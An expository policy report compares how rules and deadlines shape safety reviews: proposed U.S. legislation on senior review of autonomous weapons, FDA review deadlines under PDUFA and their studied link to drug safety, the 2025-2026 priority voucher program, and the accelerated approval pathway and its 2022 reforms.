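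Other changes in the bill would add work. It would require verification before prototyping or formal development, whereas the directive does not restrict prototypes. Horowitz calls it a myth that the Pentagon restricts prototypes, but the bill would make it partly true. The bill would also extend the review to many AI systems that are not weapons. It would separate weapons that pose little risk to people if they fail from those that pose moderate or high risk, but it would not give the low-risk group a shorter review.

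Each verification would last three years. A weapon in service for 20 years would need six more after the first, even if nobody changed it. Under the directive, an approval has no expiry date, and a weapon needs a new one only if its software, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially. Checking an unchanged weapon regularly has some value, because an enemy can learn to fool the weapon.

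The bill would make updates easier by treating a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too. If engineers updated the software every month, about 36 versions could rely on one verification, so testing would be less likely to fall behind the software. The bill does not define "substantially similar", but read literally, it requires each version to resemble one that officials verified, not just the version before it. This guards against many small updates adding up to a very different weapon, though an official would still have to notice when a version had become too different.

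The bill's exemptions would be broader in some ways than the directive's. A supervised weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks and targets only equipment would be exempt whatever it was defending, while the directive limits the matching exemption to the defense of bases and crewed vehicles. Exempt weapons would also fall outside the bill's testing rules, which apply only to systems that its general policy covers. The directive's testing rules could still apply to them, but those rules would remain policy that the Pentagon can change.

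Another exception covers weapons that nobody monitors continuously. After completing the review, the secretary could exempt such a weapon by finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under constant human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days, the only deadline in the process. If none objected, the exemption would stand, which reverses the default that a weapon needs approval to go ahead.

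The bill has no general waiver like the deputy secretary's. The only requirement with its own waiver would be the updated legal review before fielding, which the under secretary for research could waive temporarily for a real-world conflict or a "compelling national interest". In 2012, legal review was the one requirement the deputy secretary could not waive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the bill in its draft of the annual defense act, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The Republican majority accepted the language, giving it support from both parties. The committee's version would require each weapon to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, and record how it selected its targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses,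 which is much of what researchers would need to study safety.

The requirement for a way to intervene could make some weapons harder to approve. Horowitz's missile that nobody can call back might fail it, depending on how officials interpreted the law. A clear law can settle a dispute over the rules by making them stricter, which would leave developers who had hoped for the looser reading worse off.

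The committee sent its draft to the full Senate on June 15, 2026, as *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in July in an unrelated dispute over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, cites the defense act by its Senate bill number, which suggests the act had not become law when the committee wrote the summary. Until Congress enacts something like the Coons-Reed bill, senior review depends on the directive.

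### Fewer testers and faster orders

A clear procedure also needs people to carry it out. The Pentagon's office for operational testing sets standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the results are good enough. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

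Suppose the office has enough staff to examine 30 weapons a year properly, and 20 autonomous weapons arrive. If the cut reduced its capacity in proportion, it could examine ten. The procedure would still be clear, but the office would have to either make the other ten wait or give each of the 20 half the usual attention, which would avoid the delay but mean officials approved weapons on weaker evidence. The effect depends on how much of the work other testers could take over, and on whether Congress agrees to the cut.

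Pressure to approve weapons quickly has grown at the same time, particularly for defenses against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive in 2026 to speed up the military's counter-drone work. A supervised weapon that defends a base or ship by shooting down small drones usually qualifies for an exemption from senior review, because the drones have nobody on board. For exempt weapons, the directive can save time only in ordinary steps such as testing, purchasing and training, so the clearer senior review will have contributed little if they reach bases sooner.

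A provision drafted in the House Armed Services Committee is closer to what the supporters of clarity want. It would have the Army set standards for networked, autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones. A standard for one kind of weapon could set how many drones it must stop and how rarely it may fire at a friendly aircraft, which the general directive cannot do. Developers would then know what their weapons had to achieve as well as what paperwork to submit, but the weapons would be safer only if the Army set the standards high enough and tested the weapons against them.

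## Do deadlines for drug reviewers let more unsafe drugs through?

The Pentagon's senior review has no time limit, so a weapons developer cannot tell when it will end. Since 1992, the FDA has promised to act on most new drug applications by a set date, called a *review deadline*. Drug companies and patient groups wanted quicker reviews and got them. Critics argue that the FDA now finishes some reviews before it is ready, so dangerous drugs reach patients, or useful drugs reach them without the right warnings.

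### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the late 1980s the FDA took about 2.6 years to review a typical new drug. AIDS activists and other groups pressed for faster access, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Grabowski and Wang describe its terms in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* A company pays a fee when it applies for approval, which was $573,500 in fiscal year 2004 for an application with clinical data. The FDA must spend the money on reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency promised to finish 90% of its reviews within set deadlines, which were 6 months for a priority drug (one that looks like a significant advance on existing treatments) and 12 months, later 10, for a standard drug.

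If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by refusing it or telling the company what it must fix first. A company therefore knows roughly when the FDA will decide, but has no guarantee of approval. A reviewer who runs out of time can send the application back, which may delay a good drug.

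The FDA still has good reason to be punctual. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and it looks at how well the agency has met its deadlines. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Reviews got shorter, but the size of the drop depends on which drugs one counts. KFF Health News reports that reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Grabowski and Wang cite a study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues in which review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Reviews were already getting faster before PDUFA, and Berndt's team attributed about two-thirds of the drop, or six to seven months, to the law.

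In Grabowski and Wang's data, average review time fell from 43 months to 19 for standard drugs and from 29 to 10 for priority drugs. The actual drop was probably smaller, because the older group includes only drugs that companies submitted before the law took effect and the FDA approved in 1992 or later, many of which had been under review for years.

Shorter reviews need not be less careful, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Suppose five people used to spend 24 months on an application, which is 120 months of work. Ten people can do the same amount in 12 months, but if the deadline drops to ten months, the FDA needs to add two more people. Whether reviews become less thorough depends on whether hiring keeps up with the deadlines. Extra staff also cannot make some evidence arrive sooner, such as reports of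 side effects from countries where the drug is already on sale.

### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines make reviewers rush, safety problems should be more common among drugs that the FDA approved just before the deadline. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist, tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved within two months of the deadline with 216 that it approved at other times, all from 1993 to 2004. Of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a boxed warning, compared with seven (3%) of the others.

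The FDA replied that its records of approval times differed from the study's and that it could not reproduce the results. Janet Woodcock, then its director of drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and called the deadlines "guidelines". Another official had told managers earlier that year that they could miss a deadline if necessary. But the FDA had already approved all the drugs in the study by then, so this permission is weak evidence of how free reviewers had felt to miss deadlines.

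Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures he published, which run to 2005.

| When the FDA approved the drug | Original figures | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 14% of 97 drugs had a serious safety problem | 15% of 88 drugs |
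| At other times | 3% of 216 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

Drugs approved near the deadline still had the higher rate of problems, but the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from more than four to about three. The revised percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs with problems among those approved near the deadline and 11 among those approved at other times. With so few cases, a dispute over a handful of approval dates matters a good deal. If better records moved three of those 13 drugs into the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%.

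Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug center, had a more basic objection, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. He said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, while Carpenter's team had counted fewer than a third. The two sides may have treated repeat reviews differently, in which a company has fixed the problems the FDA found and applied again.

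If Throckmorton is right, approval near the deadline is not evidence that the FDA rushed, and the drugs in the comparison group are the unusual ones. Many of them probably went through an extra round of review, which gave the FDA more time and perhaps more data. The study would then show that extra rounds catch problems, but it wouldn't show that deadlines cause them.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data on 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008 to calculate how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug still waiting. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For priority drugs submitted before the deadline law, the likelihood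 did not peak in the sixth month.

For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and moved to month 10 after the deadline became 10 months. That shift is hard to explain unless the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

The safety results are less certain because few drugs had problems. Among 337 drugs approved after 1992, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for the rest. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Given the standard errors, the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

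In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the question with corrected data and accounted for other factors that might explain the pattern. They found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, so he, like Carpenter, had a stake in the answer. Their result doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because with so few withdrawals, a real effect could easily be statistically insignificant.

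### What a rushed reviewer might miss

Reviewers cannot find a side effect that never occurred in the trials, even with a few more weeks to read the data. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people take the drug after approval, it will harm about 100 of them. A slower review would therefore also have missed most of the rare dangers that emerge after approval, unless reports from patients abroad arrived during the delay.

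Rushing is more likely to damage the last steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the label's wording. In a 2003 survey by federal inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". Carpenter's team found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside advisers. Drugs approved just before their deadlines also seemed to get less outside advice than other drugs, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the team's two models.

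If deadlines mainly lead to worse labels, they mostly let through drugs with unsafe instructions rather than unsafe drugs. A boxed warning added three years after approval may mean that patients took the drug at the wrong dose, or with the wrong medicine, in the meantime. A slower review would have added the warning sooner but would not have kept the drug off the market.

Carpenter wanted Congress to rely more on hiring staff and less on strict deadlines, but he told the Harvard News Office that his team was not arguing for an end to deadlines. The FDA had already begun to follow them less strictly in the spring of 2008.

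### Drugs before and after the law

Deadlines could also make reviewers hurry from the first day of a review. Comparing drugs from before and after the law would capture this effect, which a comparison of just-in-time approvals with others would miss.

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (*Health Affairs*, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA, with up to 16 years of follow-up. Of every 100 drugs approved after the law, 26.7 later acquired a new boxed warning or left the market, up from 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. That is an increase of about a quarter, but the comparison could not establish that the law was the cause.

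The FDA may have become better at noticing problems or readier to issue warnings. Either change would increase the number of boxed warnings even if the drugs were no more dangerous. Withdrawals also depend on the agency's judgment, but they are a more drastic step. Berndt's team found that the share of new drugs withdrawn from the market was about the same before and after PDUFA.

Grabowski and Wang measured harm more directly, by counting serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays, reported to the FDA for 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. The count covered each drug's launch year and the two years after it. After adjusting for sales, the age and sex of the patients, the type of disease and how new the drug was, they found that drugs with shorter reviews did not have significantly more serious events.

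In one version of their calculation, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year. The link was no longer statistically significant when they gave less weight to very long reviews, and they suspect that a few unusual drugs produced it. A long review also isn't always a careful one. The abortion pill mifepristone, for example, took 54 months to win approval amid political controversy.

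A drug's novelty mattered much more than the length of its review. Priority drugs had 57 more serious events a year than comparable standard drugs, against an average of 60 for all drugs. Priority drugs also get the fastest reviews, so a study that ignored novelty would wrongly attribute the dangers of new kinds of treatment to the speed of review.

The FDA may accept such dangers when it judges that a drug's benefit outweighs them, as it did with the breast cancer drug Herceptin. It approved Herceptin in 1998 in slightly less than five months, with a boxed warning about the risk of heart failure. Because the FDA already knew about this risk, neither the warning nor the heart failures that followed are evidence of a rushed review.

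Grabowski and Wang's result leaves out one way that faster review can hurt American patients. Before PDUFA, most new drugs went on sale in other countries first, and American regulators could learn from what happened there. A drug that reached the United States 12 months after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious events a year than one launched in the United States first. Faster reviews shorten that gap, but the study compared drugs with the same gap, so its result excludes the extra harm from shortening it. This harm does not come from careless reviewing, and slower American review would not have prevented all of it, because patients abroad would have suffered the side effects instead.

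### How the studies could all be right

A deadline can harm some patients even if the law that created it doesn't make the average drug more dangerous. Suppose that before the law, 10 of every 100 new drugs turned out to have a serious problem. The law's fees pay for more reviewers, who cut the rate to 8% for the 75 drugs that get enough time, but rushed reviews raise it to 16% for the 25 approved just before the deadline. That makes six problem drugs in the first group and four in the second, so the total is still 10.

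In that case, Carpenter's method would show twice the rate of problems in drugs approved near the deadline, and a comparison of drugs before and after the law would show no change. The best policy would be to keep the new reviewers and give them more time on difficult applications. Ending the program would bring back the old staffing and the old delays.

The studies also followed drugs for different lengths of time. Grabowski and Wang stopped at the second year after launch, because people report most adverse events early. The *Health Affairs* study followed drugs long enough to include a danger that took ten years to recognize. Long follow-up gives real dangers more time to emerge, but it makes drugs harder to compare on equal terms, because monitoring can improve in the meantime and doctors can start prescribing a drug to new kinds of patients.

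The change in the standard deadline can help separate the effect of haste from these trends. The limit fell from 12 months to 10 for standard drugs but stayed at six for priority drugs. If the shorter deadline did harm, safety problems should have risen more among standard drugs than among priority drugs, whereas better monitoring should have affected both. But only a few dozen new drugs are approved each year, so this comparison might miss a moderate effect.

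### Life-years gained and lost

None of these safety studies counts the patients who lived longer because a good drug arrived sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to estimate both the benefits and the harms of faster review. Using sales, review times and withdrawals, they estimated that PDUFA's faster access was worth $14 to 31 billion to patients and drug companies combined, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

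They compare this gain with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They call this an extreme upper bound because they attribute every withdrawal to PDUFA and assume that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The estimate of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years gained is a benefit of $14 to 31 billion converted at $100,000 per life-year, rather than a count of people who lived longer. That benefit includes $7 to 11 billion that went to drug companies. Patients alone gained $7 to 20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the 56,000 lost.

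The result depends on valuing a year of life at $100,000. At $300,000, the same total gain equals only about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end is below the possible loss of 56,000. Philipson and Sun value the loss of safety at no more than $5.6 to 16.6 billion, which is the value of 56,000 life-years at roughly $100,000 and $300,000 each. They put the gain at $18 to 31 billion, so by their estimates the benefit exceeds the harm even in the worst case.

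The upper bound may be too low, however, because Philipson's team counted deaths from reports that people chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004, shows how large the undercount can be. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues compared patients in a California health plan who took Vioxx with patients who took other painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide, about 44% of them fatal.

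Even the lower figure means about 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost only five years of life, the total is about 194,000 life-years, more than three times the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs combined. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx without a deadline, in which case PDUFA is responsible only for the harm Vioxx did by arriving earlier. But the harm from one popular drug can outweigh the benefit of many good decisions, and an average over hundreds of drugs can hide that harm.

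### A review in two months

PDUFA gave drug companies faster reviews and let them plan around a decision date. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, the FDA's 2025 program of one- to two-month reviews, did less to help companies plan.

Vouchers gave companies more contact with FDA staff and a rolling review, in which a company submits parts of its application as it finishes them. Some of the promised speed may therefore come from work done before the official review begins. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says that the usual review team makes its own recommendation and then discusses it with a council that includes senior officials. The FDA center responsible for that type of product makes the decision.

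The first nine companies received vouchers on October 16, 2025, and the first approval followed less than eight weeks later, on December 9. That approval was meant to strengthen American production of an antibiotic. The fourth was for a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug already on sale. The fifth, on April 1, 2026, was the first for a new molecular entity, an active ingredient that the FDA had not approved before. Reviewers have less to learn about a familiar drug, so the early approvals provide little evidence about how safely the FDA could review an unfamiliar one in two months.

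Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, the FDA had approved 12 by November 2026. McGovern reports that nine others remained in the program, which leaves one unaccounted for. The FDA's public list gives the dates of awards and approvals but doesn't include refusals. It also doesn't show when each company completed its application, so we can't tell from the list alone how often the agency met its target. A drug still waiting has not necessarily missed the deadline, since its maker may not have finished applying.

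The program may have contributed little to some of the approvals. The council did not vet the two most recent approvals, enlicitide for high cholesterol and daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer. The FDA approved daraxonrasib about as fast as it usually approves breakthrough cancer drugs.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The 1992 law had paired its deadlines with money for staff, but the voucher program began in the year of the FDA's layoffs, and in 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs. If experienced reviewers moved to voucher drugs, other companies may have waited longer for reviews.

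It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews were less safe, and there may never be enough drugs to tell. At the rate in the *Health Affairs* study, about three in every 12 new drugs would get a boxed warning or leave the market within 16 years. If four of the 12 voucher drugs did so, the extra one could easily be due to chance.

The FDA's way of choosing winners also made the program hard to plan around. In December 2025 the agency announced that it had "proactively" given a voucher to a drug with strong trial results. A company could not tell from the program's five priorities whether its own drug would get one. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* describes industry requests for more openness, including about how the pilot would become permanent. At a public hearing on June 4, 2026, companies suggested improvements and several observers criticized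 the whole idea, as RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program* reports. Barrie adds that experts questioned the program's wider benefits for the industry.

The program depended heavily on FDA commissioner Marty Makary. After he left in May 2026, the agency awarded no more vouchers. In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. By then, career scientists were again overseeing the timing of the nine remaining reviews. The health department disputes the report and said the FDA was using comments from the June hearing to refine the pilot.

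A new commissioner could revive the program or end it, but companies cannot tell when one will arrive. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, that same month. Gardner (2026) reports in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* that analysts did not expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency, but thought a Democratic-controlled Congress would probably choose the next leader.

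Three of the vouchers had gone to companies developing psychedelic treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, after an executive order in April. The Reuters report did not give the status of their applications. Any of the companies that budgeted for a two-month review could now run out of money before the FDA decides.

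## Drugs approved before their benefit is proved

A review deadline limits how long the FDA takes to review an application, but a company has usually spent years on trials before it applies. *Accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992, shortens those trials. The agency lets a company sell a drug on early evidence that it works, and the company must prove its benefit afterward. Most of the time saved comes from requiring less proof before sale, so the program tests the effect of lower standards more than the effect of clear procedures. It also tests whether a reviewer can approve a product early and correct any mistakes later.

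### Evidence that stands in for longer life

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval to the AIDS crisis, when strict trial standards kept new treatments from people with a fatal disease. A trial that measures survival has to run until enough patients have died to compare the groups. The FDA therefore agreed to accept a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that stands in for a longer or better life. In cancer trials, this is often the share of patients whose tumors shrink.

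The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. After approval, the company must run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether the drug provides that benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The agency reserves the program for serious conditions with few good treatments, where patients have the most to lose by waiting.

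A surrogate measure, such as tumor growth, can predict a drug's benefit but not its side effects. In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it seemed to delay the growth of tumors. Later trials found that it did not help patients live longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment itself, and the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

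### How many drugs were confirmed

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau, Hwang and colleagues followed all 166 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the agency had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, after a median of 3.1 years, and withdrawn 30 (18%), after a median of 3.8 years. The other 34 had no final decision.

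Full approval did not always mean that patients lived longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Quality of life was reported in 35, and 14 of those found an improvement. Some of the other drugs may also lengthen life, but this can be hard to detect because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike.

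Trials of the drugs that lengthened survival also finished sooner, and those drugs won full approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. A large effect shows up faster in a trial, and a company with a weak drug has less reason to hurry. Tibau and colleagues therefore suggest that doctors treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning.

Many of the trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit are late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved based on trials with no comparison group. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 were past their deadlines. Those withdrawn by the FDA by August 2025 had kept their approval for five years on average and ten at most. The agency has defended its record on older approvals. According to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated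 Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, only 6% of drugs with an accelerated approval at least ten years old were still on sale without proof of benefit. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which can be tested in patients only during an outbreak.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues studied early access among patients in Medicare, the US health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). About 179,000 of these patients received a cancer drug under an accelerated approval granted between 2012 and 2020. The researchers combined survival figures from trials with Medicare records and estimated that the patients gained 76,164 years of life in total. That gain went to the 45% who took a drug that lengthened survival, an average of nearly a year each. Another 17% took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew.

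Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is within the range of $100,000 to $300,000 that economists applied when valuing faster drug reviews. But the cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. A program like this can be worth having even if most of its approvals achieve little, as long as it includes a few very good drugs.

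### Keytruda and Makena

Merck's Keytruda, which helps the immune system attack tumors, is one of those very good drugs. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval in 2015. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the drug significantly improved ten-year survival compared with earlier treatments. Its later approval for lung cancer was one of the three approvals that produced most of the Medicare gain.

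Merck says the program made Keytruda available about three years sooner. The company has an interest in reporting a large number, and the two approvals for melanoma were only about a year apart. But without early approval, Merck might have developed the drug more slowly.

The FDA also gave Keytruda accelerated approval for a type of stomach cancer in 2017 and for small cell lung cancer in 2019. Both approvals appear in FDA's *Withdrawn*, the agency's list of cancer approvals no longer in force. The lung cancer approval ended after 21 months and the stomach cancer approval after more than four years. Merck could give up these uses and keep selling Keytruda, which was successful in other uses.

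Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, had no other use. The FDA approved it in 2011 because women who took it in a trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The agency took this as a sign that their babies would be healthier. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies.

The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but its maker contested the proposal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Pregnant women had been able to get it for 12 years, and for the last three and a half, the best available evidence was that it did not work.

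### When it pays to approve early

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this problem mathematically. A regulator starts with some probability that a product is good and revises it as evidence arrives. Testing before release costs money. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no extra research cost, but if the product is bad, people suffer while the regulator learns.

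The best policy in the model sets three thresholds for the probability that a product is good. Before release, the regulator should abandon the product if the probability falls below the lowest threshold and release it if the probability rises above the highest. After release, the regulator should withdraw it if the probability falls below the middle threshold. If the release threshold were 70% and the withdrawal threshold 40%, a drug already on sale with a 55% chance of being good should stay on sale, but an unreleased drug with the same chance should not yet be approved. A reviewer who keeps a drug on sale on weaker evidence than approval would require is therefore not necessarily inconsistent.

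In the model, withdrawal is immediate and costs nothing. A simpler example shows the effect of slow withdrawal. Suppose a drug will either add or take away 100 years of life among its patients each year, and a three-year trial will show which. If the FDA waits for the trial and the drug is good, patients lose three years of benefit. If the FDA approves the drug immediately and it is bad, patients are harmed until the FDA withdraws it. If that harm lasts *h* years, early approval is on average at least as good for patients as waiting when the chance that the drug is good is at least *h*/(*h* + 3). The table uses a ten-year period.

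| What happens after early approval if the drug is bad | Years of harm | Chance of being good needed to approve early |
|---|---|---|
| Trial takes 3 years, withdrawal is immediate | 3 | 50% |
| Trial takes 3 years, withdrawal takes 6 months | 3.5 | 54% |
| Trial takes 5 years because few patients enroll, withdrawal is immediate | 5 | 63% |
| Trial takes 3 years, withdrawal takes 30 months | 5.5 | 65% |
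| The FDA never withdraws the drug | 10 | 77% |

Early approval is defensible to the extent that evidence continues to arrive after approval and regulators can withdraw drugs that turn out not to work. A regulator that expects either condition to fail should require more proof before approval.

Whether the FDA's record would justify early approval in this example depends on what counts as a good drug. Of the 132 cancer uses in the Tibau study with a final outcome, 77% won full approval, which is enough for every row of the table, but only 26% had shown longer survival, which isn't enough for any row. The example is harsh on early approval because many failed drugs do little harm. If a bad drug did half as much harm as a good one did good, the share of good drugs needed in the first row would fall from 50% to 33%.

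### What liability adds

A company's incentives differ from the regulator's. In the model of Henry and colleagues, the company makes the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Making the company pay for harm can correct this, but it can also make the company too cautious, because the company doesn't receive all the benefit of a good product.

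Suppose a good drug is worth 10 units a year to society, of which the company earns 4, and a bad drug causes society a loss of 6 units a year. If we ignore what anyone might learn from further use, society gains from selling the drug when the chance that it is good is above 37.5%. If the company bears the full loss of 6, it will sell the drug only when that chance is above 60%. Reducing the company's loss to 2.4 lowers its threshold to 37.5%. But the company still gets only 40% of a good drug's value to society, so it has too little reason to pay for testing.

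Henry and colleagues conclude that the right mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If that benefit is small, liability is useful and regulators can set the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal. If it is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the law should protect the company from liability, and regulators should be somewhat lenient about approval and withdrawal so that the company finds testing worthwhile. American law does not follow this rule closely. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval does not protect drug makers from injury lawsuits under state law. The strictest form of device approval, however, often does protect device makers from such suits.

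The case for lenient approval depends on evidence continuing to arrive after release, whatever the company does. Under accelerated approval, the company runs and pays for the confirmatory trial, so it gains by delaying it if it expects a bad result. If the regulator is also lenient about withdrawing drugs, the company has even less reason to finish the trial.

Withdrawal is also final in the model, which is not always true of real drugs. The FDA withdrew Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in 2023. It approved the drug again in 2025, in combination with two other drugs and with special safety controls. If a company can come back with better evidence, a mistaken withdrawal does less damage, so the regulator can act sooner.

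### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress tightened the accelerated approval program after a dispute over Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's outside advisers had voted against ordinary approval because the evidence that the drug helped patients was too weak. In June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval instead, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three advisers resigned. The program was meant to let patients have a drug before trials could measure its benefit, but Biogen had already run trials to measure Aduhelm's benefit.

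In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of every year. The FDA can set enrollment targets and completion dates, and RAPS reports that it can withdraw approval if a company doesn't pursue its trial diligently.

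The law also set out a clearer process for withdrawing approval. Previously, according to the law firm Troutman (2024), the company was entitled to a hearing, but the rest of the procedure was unsettled. Now the FDA must explain its proposal to withdraw approval, offer a meeting, allow a written appeal and take public comments. It must also consult outside advisers if the company asks.

The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, another drug for multiple myeloma, and finished in seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But the seven months started when the FDA formally proposed withdrawal. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* notes that advisers had voted 14 to 2 against the drug in September 2022, 17 months before the withdrawal.

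Requiring confirmatory trials to start early could save more time. In the Tibau study, cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were already under way at approval received full approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Some of that gap probably exists because companies that believe in their drugs have more reason to start trials early.

Withdrawals became more common before the new law. The FDA lists eight withdrawn cancer approvals up to the end of 2020, 14 in 2021 and 2022, all before Congress acted, and nine in 2023 and 2024. The FDA's cancer center had begun its own push in 2021 to monitor these approvals, so the law cannot explain all of the withdrawals.

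### How the FDA used its powers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the FDA had published guidance on when a trial counts as "underway". The trial must have a realistic completion date, show progress toward it and have started enrolling patients. This makes the company's obligation clearer and stricter. The agency still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for a disease that affects fewer than 150 Americans, and let the company wait until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

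The FDA still grants accelerated approvals after the reform, including 11 for cancer in 2025, which covered eight of the year's 17 new cancer drugs. But a drug with weak evidence may not qualify. Fidler (2026), in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, reports that the two companies dropped their bid for accelerated approval in September after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it, and lost a lead over several competitors as a result.

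Most withdrawals still happen with the company's agreement. In June 2026 Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced that its lung cancer drug Zepzelca had failed its confirmatory trial. Patients who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on chemotherapy, though they had fewer serious side effects. Jazz planned to ask the FDA to remove previously treated small cell lung cancer from the drug's label, and the withdrawal took effect on September 30 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

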